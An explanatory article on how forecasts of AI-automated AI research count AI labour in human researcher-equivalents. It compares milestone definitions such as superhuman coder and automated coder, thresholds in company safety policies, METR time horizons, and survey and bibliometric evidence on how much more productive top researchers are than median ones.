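# Median Engineers, Top Researchers and the Human Units Used in Forecasts of Automated AI Research

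## What does it mean to count AI labour in human researchers?

AI systems now do a growing part of the research and engineering that goes into improving AI. As they take over more of this work, progress may speed up, perhaps a great deal, and several groups try to forecast what will happen. Forecasters usually describe such systems in human units, such as a million researchers, a scientist as good as an AI company's best, or a staff that works four times as fast. A *researcher-equivalent* is an amount of AI labour that matches the work of one human researcher of a stated quality. The *human benchmark* is the person or group with whom the forecaster compares the AI, such as an entry-level researcher, a company's median researcher or its best one.

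### The research cycle

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying what others have done. Much of this work is a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a way for a language model to handle long texts with less compute. Someone writes the code and starts a small training run on the company's chips. The researcher then decides whether the results support the idea and chooses what to try next.

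Computing power, or compute, limits the loop. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical month at a leading company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run. Teams divide the rest, which forecasters call experiment compute. Each team does about one small-scale training run a week and debugs its code on still smaller runs in between. Ideas that do well are tested at larger scales, and a few end up in the big run. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers asked to imagine abundant AI labour still named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

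Kokotajlo and Lifland split the work of the loop into two kinds of activity. *Experiment implementation* is the engineering part: coding, running and monitoring experiments. *Experiment selection* is thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results. Skill at selection is called *research taste*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as roughly how fast a person learns from experiments. Given the same code and chips, one researcher might spend a month on a method that was never going to work, while another drops it after a day and draws the right lesson from the failure.

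Forecasters treat implementation and taste separately because they expect AI to master them at different times. AI systems have a great deal of code to learn from, and developers can test code much faster than anyone can tell whether a research direction was wise. All eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two foresaw AI agents that would write and run experiments from a plain description, while another two expected only modest help. Owen also found that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but matters a great deal to a project's productivity, so the hours researchers spend on a task are a poor guide to its importance. The interviews date from 2024, before the present generation of coding agents, but the split has lasted. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic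 wrote that the acceleration it saw with its Mythos Preview model was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgement.

In the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), the successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and automated research taste lets it choose better ones. Further gains in coding matter less as compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck.

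### Speed, copies and quality

AI labour can exceed human labour in speed, number of copies or quality. An AI researcher working at 50 times human speed does about a working year's tasks in a week. A company that has trained one capable system can run thousands of copies of it at once. A higher-quality researcher does work that a weaker one would not have done at all, such as spotting the flaw in an experiment before it uses any compute.

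Redwood Research's 2025 essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a company that has just fully automated its AI research could run the equivalent of 20,000 instances, each at 50 times human speed, which gives 1,000,000 researcher-equivalents. The essay gets the 50 by multiplying 3 for working around the clock without tiring, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for shifting between cheaper and more expensive computation, then rounding the product down from 60. The total would mean little without a stated quality, which the essay sets at about that of the tenth-best human AI research scientist.

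AI labour equal to a million human researchers could mean a million workers at normal speed or 20,000 at 50 times normal speed. Both supply the same number of working hours, but the 20,000 will usually get further, because many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. A fast worker can take ten dependent steps in the time an ordinary worker needs for one, and adding more ordinary workers doesn't speed up that sequence.

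A forecaster who predicts a thousand researcher-equivalents without specifying the kind of researcher has left out a large part of the claim, because the number of median researchers who match one top researcher varies with the work. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company with enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher can draw insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little because they arrive at the same two insights, so a thousand of them would yield less than one superstar. The example is stylised, since real researchers have different blind spots and some of the thousand would surely find something the others missed. It also concerns a task where compute is scarce and judgement decides the outcome. On a task such as writing tests for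 a large body of code, a thousand competent engineers would far outproduce one superstar.

### Labour multipliers and progress multipliers

Statements that AI makes research "four times faster" conflate two quantities. A *labour multiplier* is how much more or better work staff do with AI than without it, while a *progress multiplier* is how much faster AI itself improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier as the number of weeks an AI company would need without modern AI help to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with it. They count only better software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI, and exclude gains from larger training runs.

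The progress multiplier is usually the smaller of the two, since labour is only one ingredient of progress. If staff work four times as fast while the number of chips stays the same, each experiment takes as long as it did before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, expresses this with a standard formula from economics:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

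Each exponent gives the weight of its ingredient. If labour and compute both quadruple, research goes four times as fast. If only labour quadruples, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs. Faster staff don't make training runs bigger, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by a factor of only about 1.75. The exponents are judgements, and the essay treats labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Across that range, quadrupling labour makes research between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

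The reduction is just as large when the estimate starts from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated the resulting research speedup by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gives them no help with anything else (Kwa, 2026). On the simplest economic model, output per researcher then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Applying the same 0.55 exponent, which Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, gives a research speedup of about 1.8 times.

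The figure of eight is itself uncertain, because lines of code are a crude measure of work. In a METR trial from early 2025, the ten developers whose work with and without AI could be compared added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is near the middle of that range, Kwa puts the gain per researcher at 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of his model in which AI speeds up important code less than trivial code. Staff may also write programs that add little to research and that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa still thinks a figure above 2 is likely, with 2.5 as his central estimate, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

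Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a similar pattern in a more extreme case. They guess that if AI sped up coding about a hundredfold, algorithmic progress would go about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss them.

Better research judgement can speed up progress even when AI saves researchers no time. A common argument holds that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes half of researchers' time, research as a whole can at most double in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this ignores the value of what the researchers do. An AI that was poor at coding but superb at choosing experiments could more than double progress without saving any implementation time, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Choosing better experiments raises the return on each unit of compute, whereas running AIs faster or in more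 copies mostly adds labour that has to wait for compute. The choice between a median and a top researcher as the benchmark can therefore matter more than the number of copies.

### Median, percentile and standard deviation

To say how good a researcher is, forecasters place the person within a group. The median researcher stands in the middle: half the group is better and half is worse. A percentile gives the share of the group that someone outperforms, so a researcher at the 90th percentile is better than nine in ten. The *standard deviation* (SD) is a unit of spread. If skill follows the familiar bell curve, or normal distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the middle, and the numbers thin out quickly further away. Redwood Research translates SDs into ranks for a profession of two million people:

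| SDs above the median | Position in the profession | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | median | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 84th percentile | 300,000 |
| 2 | 98th percentile | 50,000 |
| 3 | 99.9th percentile | 2,700 |
| 4 | best in 30,000 | 63 |
| 5 | just above the best person | – |

These positions depend on the group being ranked. The same essay supposes that the median employee of a leading AI company is about 1.5 SDs above the median of the whole field, and that the company's best few researchers are about 4.5 SDs above it. The company's median researcher would then outperform about 93 per cent of the field, so "as good as the median researcher" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether the median is the company's or the field's.

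A researcher's rank does not show how much more they produce than others, so forecasters often assume that research skill is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. Each further SD adds a fixed amount to a normally distributed quantity such as height (about seven centimetres for adult men), but multiplies a lognormal quantity by a fixed factor. A researcher *z* SDs above the median then produces *g*^*z* times the median output, where *g* is the factor for one SD. If *g* were 2, for example, researchers one, two and three SDs above the median would produce two, four and eight times the median output, and someone one SD below would produce half of it.

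One reason to expect this shape is that research needs several skills at once, and they seem to multiply. Epoch AI mentions engineering, coordinating many chips, and inventing algorithms. Someone 20 per cent better than a colleague at each of three such skills is 73 per cent better overall if the skills multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), compared with 60 per cent if they add. Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, and sums of many independent parts tend towards a bell curve.

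The assumption is convenient because it lets forecasters convert any ratio between two researchers into a number of SDs and then extrapolate past the best human, as some milestones in these forecasts require. It is weak at both ends of the curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that a company's hiring bar probably cuts off the lower part. There is no one to observe beyond the best human, and Redwood Research warns that returns to skill might fall off soon after that point even if they do not among people.

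### Why forecasters use human units

Measuring research output directly would be simpler than comparing AI with humans, but nobody has a good way to do it. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. It considers METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks, a serious attempt, but the tasks are small and isolated, while real projects involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and many people. Pay is not a good measure either, because companies competing for the same few people may pay far more for a slightly better researcher.

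Forecasters therefore use proxies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes two common ones, the growth of computing power and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Neither covers the whole job. Epoch AI proposes a list of over sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

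Counting AI labour in human units lets an experienced researcher at least try to estimate it. Redwood Research asks how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work, without AI help, for the company to be as well off as it is now. Its essay gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for Anthropic in April 2026, when the company had reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey without publishing the survey question. Asking how many more staff the company would need, instead of how much faster they would have to work, would produce a different number, because four times the staff is worth much less than the same staff working four times as fast.

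## Which human is the AI being compared with?

Forecasters set the human benchmark in their milestone definitions, and AI companies set it in the thresholds of their safety policies. Milestones with similar names can be based on quite different humans.

### The milestones of AI 2027

The earliest milestone in *AI 2027* is the *superhuman coder* (SC), which Kokotajlo and Lifland compare with the top coder at the leading AI company. An SC does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as this person, and the company can run 30 such agents per human researcher with 5 per cent of its compute. The agents must do equally well against top coders with other specialities.

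A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need 30,000 agents. Measured in working hours, that equals 900 top coders per researcher. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion document, requires 30 agents per research engineer instead of per researcher, so if 400 of the 1,000 were engineers, the company would need only 12,000 agents.

The *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) does the whole job of the company's best AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers. No human can serve as a benchmark for the next level, the *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the company's median researcher.

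They explain "twice as far" in two ways that don't quite agree. In the first, the AI is two doublings further above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median. In the second, the gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale. If a top researcher's labour is worth four times a median researcher's, both explanations make the SIAR 16 times as valuable as the top researcher. If it is worth ten times as much, the first makes the SIAR 40 times as valuable and the second 100 times. Later work keeps only the logarithmic version.

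*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) extends the idea to every cognitive task. The AI must be better than the best human professional by twice the gap between that person and the median professional in the whole field, rather than in one company.

### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to these forecasts, uses a main coding milestone that is easier to reach. The *Automated Coder* (AC) is AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. To qualify, the AI must be able to do a present-day company's coding with 5 per cent of the compute and no human coders, as fast as the human coders would without AI.

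The benchmark here is an existing staff at its actual size, including both its best and its ordinary engineers. An AC has to do the hardest jobs, since nobody else would be left to do them, but it doesn't need the thirtyfold speed or the thirtyfold numbers. The human coders in the comparison work without AI, unlike an engineer in 2026 who directs a group of coding agents.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) restates the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is easier to understand, but the company's preference is hard to observe because it can keep both and is unlikely to dismiss its engineers as an experiment. Forecasters will therefore have to infer the arrival of an AC from other signs.

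The other milestones keep their names from *AI 2027*, but with some changes to their definitions. An SAR must now match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as skilled as the company's top researcher. It has 1 per cent of the company's compute for this work, must also qualify as an AC, and no longer has to be 30 times faster or more numerous. The AI Futures Project defines the SIAR by its distance in SDs above the top researcher. If the top researcher is 3 SDs above the company's median, the SIAR is 6 SDs above the top researcher, or 9 above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this rarity by defining the scale through imaginary sampling, as if one could draw researchers from parallel Earths.

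The model also has a milestone called *top-human-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is more ambitious than the SIAR and less ambitious than ASI, though it may not fall between them in date. To count as a TED-AI, a system has to match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. In practice, it must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of them at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

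### The thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also use human benchmarks to set thresholds in their safety policies. When a model reaches a threshold, the company commits to stronger safeguards or closer assessment. The companies revise these policies often, so each wording below is accurate only as of its date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level is full automation of AI research. The framework gives two possible signs of this level, either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

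Until early 2026, the benchmark in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, whose work the AI had to be able to fully automate. The version that took effect in February 2026 replaced this benchmark with large, top-tier research teams. The AI would have to fully automate or dramatically accelerate their work in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as AI research.

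Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also compares AI with a team. Its automation threshold is AI that can fully do the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Because "any team" includes the best one, the human benchmark is close to that of an SAR.

These thresholds can't be ranked by job title alone. A mid-career engineer is senior to an entry-level researcher, but OpenAI's threshold concerns an assistant, whereas Anthropic's former one concerned a replacement. An assistant that fails at a third of its tasks can still be useful because the researcher notices and takes over, but a replacement has to handle those tasks too. OpenAI's High level also involves far less labor than SC, with one engineer per researcher instead of the hours of 900 top coders.

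| Milestone or threshold | Set by | Human benchmark | Group the human belongs to | Speed, copies and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Best coder | One AI company | 30 times the speed, 30 agents per researcher, 5% of compute |
| SAR (April 2025) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Best AI researcher | One AI company | As for SC |
| SIAR (April 2025) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Above the best researcher by twice the median-to-best gap | One AI company | 30 times the speed, 30 times the copies |
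| ASI (April 2025) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Above the best professional by twice the median-to-best gap | Each whole field | Roughly as for SAR |
| AC | AI Futures Project | Entire coding staff, without AI | One AI company | Equal to the staff, on 5% of compute |
| SAR (December 2025) | AI Futures Project | A research staff as skilled as its best member | One AI company | 1% of compute for research taste |
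| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Top experts in virtually all cognitive work | Each whole field | Any tenth of US remote jobs, on half of US AI compute |
| High | OpenAI, April 2025 | Mid-career research engineer, as an assistant | Not specified | One per OpenAI researcher |
| Former AI research threshold | Anthropic, until February 2026 | Entry-level remote researcher | Anthropic | Full automation |
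| Automated research | Anthropic, from February 2026 | Large, top-tier research teams | Not one company | Full automation or dramatic acceleration |
| Automation level | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any team working on AI improvement | Google | Comparable cost |

### One company or the whole field

The choice of reference group also moves any milestone that forecasters define by its distance from a median. Redwood Research guesses that a leading company's median employee is 1.5 SDs above the field's median and that its best researchers are 4.5 SDs above it, so the best are 3 SDs above their company's median. An SIAR is above the best researchers by twice that gap, which would put it at 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 SDs on the field's scale. If the definition used the field's median instead, the gap would be 4.5 SDs and the SIAR would be at 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 SDs, which is 3 SDs higher.

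This matters most when comparing an SIAR with an ASI, since both definitions use "twice the gap". For AI research, the ASI condition is harder to meet because the median person in a field is weaker than the median person at a leading company.

In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project gave ASI an even broader reference group. The "median professional" in that model is the hypothetical median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had professional training for the job. This definition is meant to keep the standard consistent between jobs. The median of actual professionals is higher in a small profession that admits only very able people than in a large one with easy entry, so using it would hold the AI to different standards. The drawback is that nobody has ever observed the benchmark person in most professions.

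A company's own staff can at least be observed, but it changes. If the company lowers its hiring bar, the median falls, which widens the gap to the best researcher and makes an SIAR harder to reach, even though no AI has changed. Under the *AI 2027* definition, a company that doubles its research staff also doubles the number of agents it must be able to run before it has an SC. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this drift by imagining that the AI arrives at a present-day company.

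### Coding or research

A company's best coder may be an ordinary judge of research directions, so the meaning of "better than the best human" depends on the kind of work. SC covers only the implementation of experiments. In the scenario Kokotajlo and Lifland consider most likely, elite human scientists would still set the direction and manage large teams of AI agents.

Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, though their definition doesn't require it. An SC with median taste would be at the very top of the company in coding but in the middle in research taste. Similarly, with Kokotajlo's settings for the December 2025 model, AI matches the research taste of the median AI company researcher when it makes coding about ten times as fast, which he thought sounded about right.

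Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), partly because people have a poor record of guessing which skills AI will find hard. If it were not, they estimated that human researchers working alone, without more chips, would take about four years to get from SC to SAR, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The long end covers cases in which developing the missing skill requires a new scientific idea. For instance, learning efficiently from little data might be necessary for research but not for engineering.

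The line between coding and research is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, forecasters from FutureSearch, who had supplied independent estimates for *Timelines Forecast*, accept that SC leaves research priorities to humans, but argue that software engineering still takes a great deal of intelligence to set priorities within a project and communicate with teammates. This was their leading candidate for unforeseen difficulties, to which they assigned 14.7 months, compared with an average of 4.3 months from Lifland and Jurkovic. If FutureSearch is right, an AI needs some of the judgement that forecasters classify as research before it can match the best coder.

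Some forecasts, such as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), treat research taste and software engineering as one skill. There is a case for this simplification, since little data exists for estimating taste separately. But the predicted date doesn't show whether AI would replace coders first and researchers some years later.

### The people behind METR's time horizons

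The most common evidence for coding milestones is METR's *time horizon*, which compares AI systems with skilled people called baseliners. The horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time baseliners need for the task. METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, meaning that it succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks that took baseliners about 15 minutes.

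A different set of baseliners would have produced a different horizon for the same AI. Suppose a top engineer finishes a task in two hours and a competent newcomer to the codebase takes six. An AI that can barely manage this task has a two-hour horizon when compared with the engineer and a six-hour horizon when compared with the newcomer. Weaker or less motivated baseliners therefore make AI look more capable.

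Lifland's estimates show how large he thinks the effect could be. He estimated the horizon an AI would need, at 80 per cent reliability, to be an SC, leaving aside the requirements for extra speed and low cost. His median was six months for real work, timed by how long the best humans take with strong incentives, and ten years for an extension of METR's task suite, timed in METR's usual way. His 80 per cent interval for the second figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.

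Ten years is 20 times as long as six months, a difference of about 4.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, the median estimate in *Timelines Forecast*, those extra doublings take about 19 months. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from 15 minutes, the extra doublings then come late in the series, when they are quick, and add only about five months. The quality of the baseliners does not explain the whole factor of 20, because METR's test tasks also differ from real work in other ways.

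Kokotajlo raised a further problem in the December 2025 model. He understood, secondhand, that METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled baseliners, though he guessed that this made little difference. If he is right about the baseliners, AI is compared with more skilled people as tasks get longer. Those people finish sooner, so METR records shorter times for the long tasks, and AI horizons appear to grow more slowly than they would if baseliners were equally skilled at every task length.

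The comparison also depends on how long the humans had. On METR's RE-Bench, the set of AI engineering tasks mentioned earlier, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result that Lifland and Jurkovic cite, about 0.6, was therefore close to the median human score after eight hours and far above the median after two. They set "saturation" of the benchmark at 1.5, which beats more than 95 per cent of the human attempts and which they took to be about the average score of the best human. However, a percentile among attempts is not the same as a percentile among people, because the score on each attempt depends on luck as well as skill.

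By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to predict when an AC will arrive by instead estimating how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies and extrapolating that speedup. One of its reasons was that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. The change also switches the human benchmark from METR's baseliners back to the company engineers whom the AI would replace.

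### What the choice of coder is worth in dates

With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model's median for AC was late 2030, and its date for SC was December 2031. The stricter coding benchmark therefore adds about a year.

The comparison is not quite exact because the AC date is the median of many simulated runs, each with different parameter values, while the SC date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median. Lifland warns in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these two methods sometimes give significantly different results.

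The estimates from April 2025 support a gap of roughly this size. *Timelines Forecast* treats the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers as a separate step after the AI has the necessary skill. Lifland's median for that step was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's was 6 and FutureSearch's was 13.5. The step covers most of the difference between AC and SC, but not the change in comparison from a whole staff to its best coder.

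Six to fourteen months is short for such an increase in labour. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a short gap because AI of a fixed ability quickly gets cheaper to run. They relied on trends in which the price of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, was falling about 50-fold a year and the number of tokens a task needs was falling even faster. FutureSearch doubted that either trend would last and expected prices to fall about tenfold a year. The difference between AC and SC would matter much more to a company short of chips than these medians suggest.

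Readers who confuse the two milestones will misjudge how far the forecasts have moved. One version of the *AI 2027* timelines model, with its parameters at their medians, put SC in January 2027. The later model puts SC in December 2031, a delay of almost five years. Comparing the earlier SC date with the later model's AC date of late 2030 makes the delay look like less than four years.

Lifland's personal forecasts are easy to misread in the same way. His median was 2030 in April 2025 and mid-2030 in April 2026, but the first date was for SC and the second for AC. If SC comes about a year after AC, his later forecast implies SC in mid-2031, about a year later than he had forecast in 2025.

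Other disagreements about the coding milestone are larger than this gap. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was mid-2028, two years before Lifland's. According to METR's simpler-model note, a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

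## How much more is a top researcher worth than a median one?

Forecasters who place AI systems above the best human researcher need to estimate how much more valuable that person is than the median researcher, a figure called the *median-to-top ratio*. An SIAR's advantage over the best researcher is the square of this ratio, so it is 4 times as valuable as that person if the ratio is 2 and 36 times as valuable if the ratio is 6. In the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*, the ratio for research taste is also one of three parameters that determine whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, along with how quickly AI's taste improves and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

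The direct evidence for this ratio comes from two small surveys. Older studies of scientists and programmers have much larger samples, but they cover other kinds of work and mostly don't measure progress.

### The survey behind AI 2027

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The question, which they give only in paraphrase, was how much faster research would go if everyone in the respondent's company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers. The median answer was 6.25, and 3.25 for research taste alone.

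In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so that five times the taste means five times the value from the same chips. On that view, a ratio of 3.25 means that a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best one could match a company of median taste with about 31 per cent of the compute. If the two survey answers can be multiplied, better engineering and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Multiplying them may not be valid, since the median answers to the two questions could come from different people.

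The median of 6.25 is imprecise because it comes from only eight answers. It is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, which could have been 5 and 7.5, or 2.5 and 10. Even if the eight respondents had been a random sample of AI company staff, a 93 per cent confidence interval for the true median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They were friends of two forecasters who expected very fast AI progress, and people in that circle may be more inclined than their colleagues to believe in large differences of talent.

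The respondents also had to compare two hypothetical companies. They had experience of working with good and ordinary colleagues, but had never seen a whole research staff improve at once while the number of chips stayed the same. In answering such a question, people can easily give the gain in labour instead of the gain in progress. A questionnaire from the same project, about the range of skill among human researchers, included an optional question on how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress. Lifland thought the answers to that question were too high, and that at least two respondents had missed the difference between labour and progress. If respondents made the same mistake when comparing the best researchers with the median, 6.25 is too high. With the exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research uses, 6.25 times the labour speed would make research only 2.7 times as fast.

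Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the speedup from having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5 times. They also estimated the speedups from separate causes, such as fewer bugs and better priorities. Multiplying each person's estimates together gave an average of about 14 times.

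Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their question in two ways. In one, everyone is as good as the best person. The other compares copies of the median researcher with copies of the best one, with a fixed compute budget. A thousand copies would all have the same blind spots, while a thousand different people, each as good as the best, would not. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this difference to matter, and they guess that a lack of diversity could reduce AI researchers' speed by 5 to about 70 per cent.

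The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that some insiders think the gap is severalfold, but it can't distinguish a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 10.

### Whether the gap stays even near the top

A later survey, with 12 respondents, tested the assumption that research taste is lognormal, meaning that each SD above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. Suppose the best of a company's 1,000 researchers, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.25 times the median taste. Each SD would then multiply taste by 1.46, and the researcher at the 90th percentile, 1.3 SDs above the median, would have about 1.6 times the median taste.

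Respondents who disagree with this pattern will place the 90th percentile somewhere else. If they put it at 2.5 times the median, taste grows by a factor of only 1.16 per SD from there to 3.25 times, so it flattens out near the top. If they put it at 1.2 times the median, the factor rises to 1.73, which means they think the top few people are far ahead of the merely very good.

Lifland compared the rise in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the rise between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both are close to 1, the ratio if taste rose equally per standard deviation in both ranges, though Lifland warned that the results should be treated with great caution.

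The analysis has to assume a group size because that size determines how many SDs separate the best person from everyone else, and respondents probably had no particular number in mind. A median near 1 could also hide a split between people who see flattening and people who see the opposite. Even a perfect result would only describe people's beliefs about other people, and an SIAR is far beyond the best of them. In the AI Futures Model, which relies on equal steps, the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, close to the 3.25 from the earlier survey.

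### Papers and patents

Counts of published work suggest much larger gaps. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the papers of 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, and those of 1,325 physicists in a table of discoveries up to 1900. In both lists the number of authors with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

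About 60 per cent of the authors had only one paper, so the median was one. If the rule held at every level of output, about 6 per cent of authors would have ten or more papers and 0.6 per cent would have a hundred or more. The best author in a thousand would have several hundred times the median output, which is about a hundred times the ratio in the surveys.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley studied research laboratories instead of whole disciplines. He found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that publication rates followed a lognormal distribution, which forecasters now assume for research skill.

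Shockley explained the shape much as Epoch AI does, by supposing that several abilities multiply. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write, and taking criticism well. In this model, someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight produces about 25 times as much (1.5^8). Finding good problems and recognising worthwhile results come close to research taste, while the other abilities have more to do with getting papers finished.

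The largest of these studies, *The Best and the Rest* by Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis (2012), covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in about 94 per cent of the samples. A power law is a distribution, like Lotka's, in which extreme cases are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. The study included 490,185 researchers, who had 943,224 publications between 2000 and 2009.

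For forecasters, the difference between a lognormal distribution and a power law matters most at the top. Under a power law, each further SD multiplies output by more than the last one did, so the step from the very good to the best is the largest. The 12-person survey showed no sign of this. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law with a normal distribution, not with a lognormal one, which also has a long upper tail. Their result is therefore evidence against normally distributed output, but much weaker evidence about which long-tailed distribution is right.

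These ratios should not go straight into a forecast, because the samples include many occasional authors, who make the best people look much more productive by comparison. The median author in Lotka's list may have been a student who published one paper and left chemistry, whereas the median researcher at an AI company works on research full time. O'Boyle and Aguinis had a similar problem. Their researchers averaged fewer than two publications in nearly ten years, and the sample left out anyone who published nothing.

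Senior authors also tend to get credit for work that others did. Lotka gave each joint paper entirely to its senior author. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that famous scientists receive more than their share of the credit for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently. Fame then brings money, equipment and able students, which lead to more papers. At an AI company, a researcher with a good record may get more chips and so more results, and it is then hard to tell how much came from the researcher and how much from the chips.

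Papers also differ in how much progress they represent. One good idea can matter more than a thousand routine papers, so counting papers understates the gap between top and median researchers if the best researchers also write the best papers. Good taste may even lower the count, since a researcher who drops a hopeless method early won't publish a paper on it.

### Programmers

The best-known figure for differences between programmers, 28 to 1, comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). The experiment was designed to test whether people debug faster at a terminal connected directly to the computer than by handing in a job and waiting for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations and one to find a way through a maze. The differences between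 individuals were much larger than the difference between the two ways of working. On the algebra program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6.

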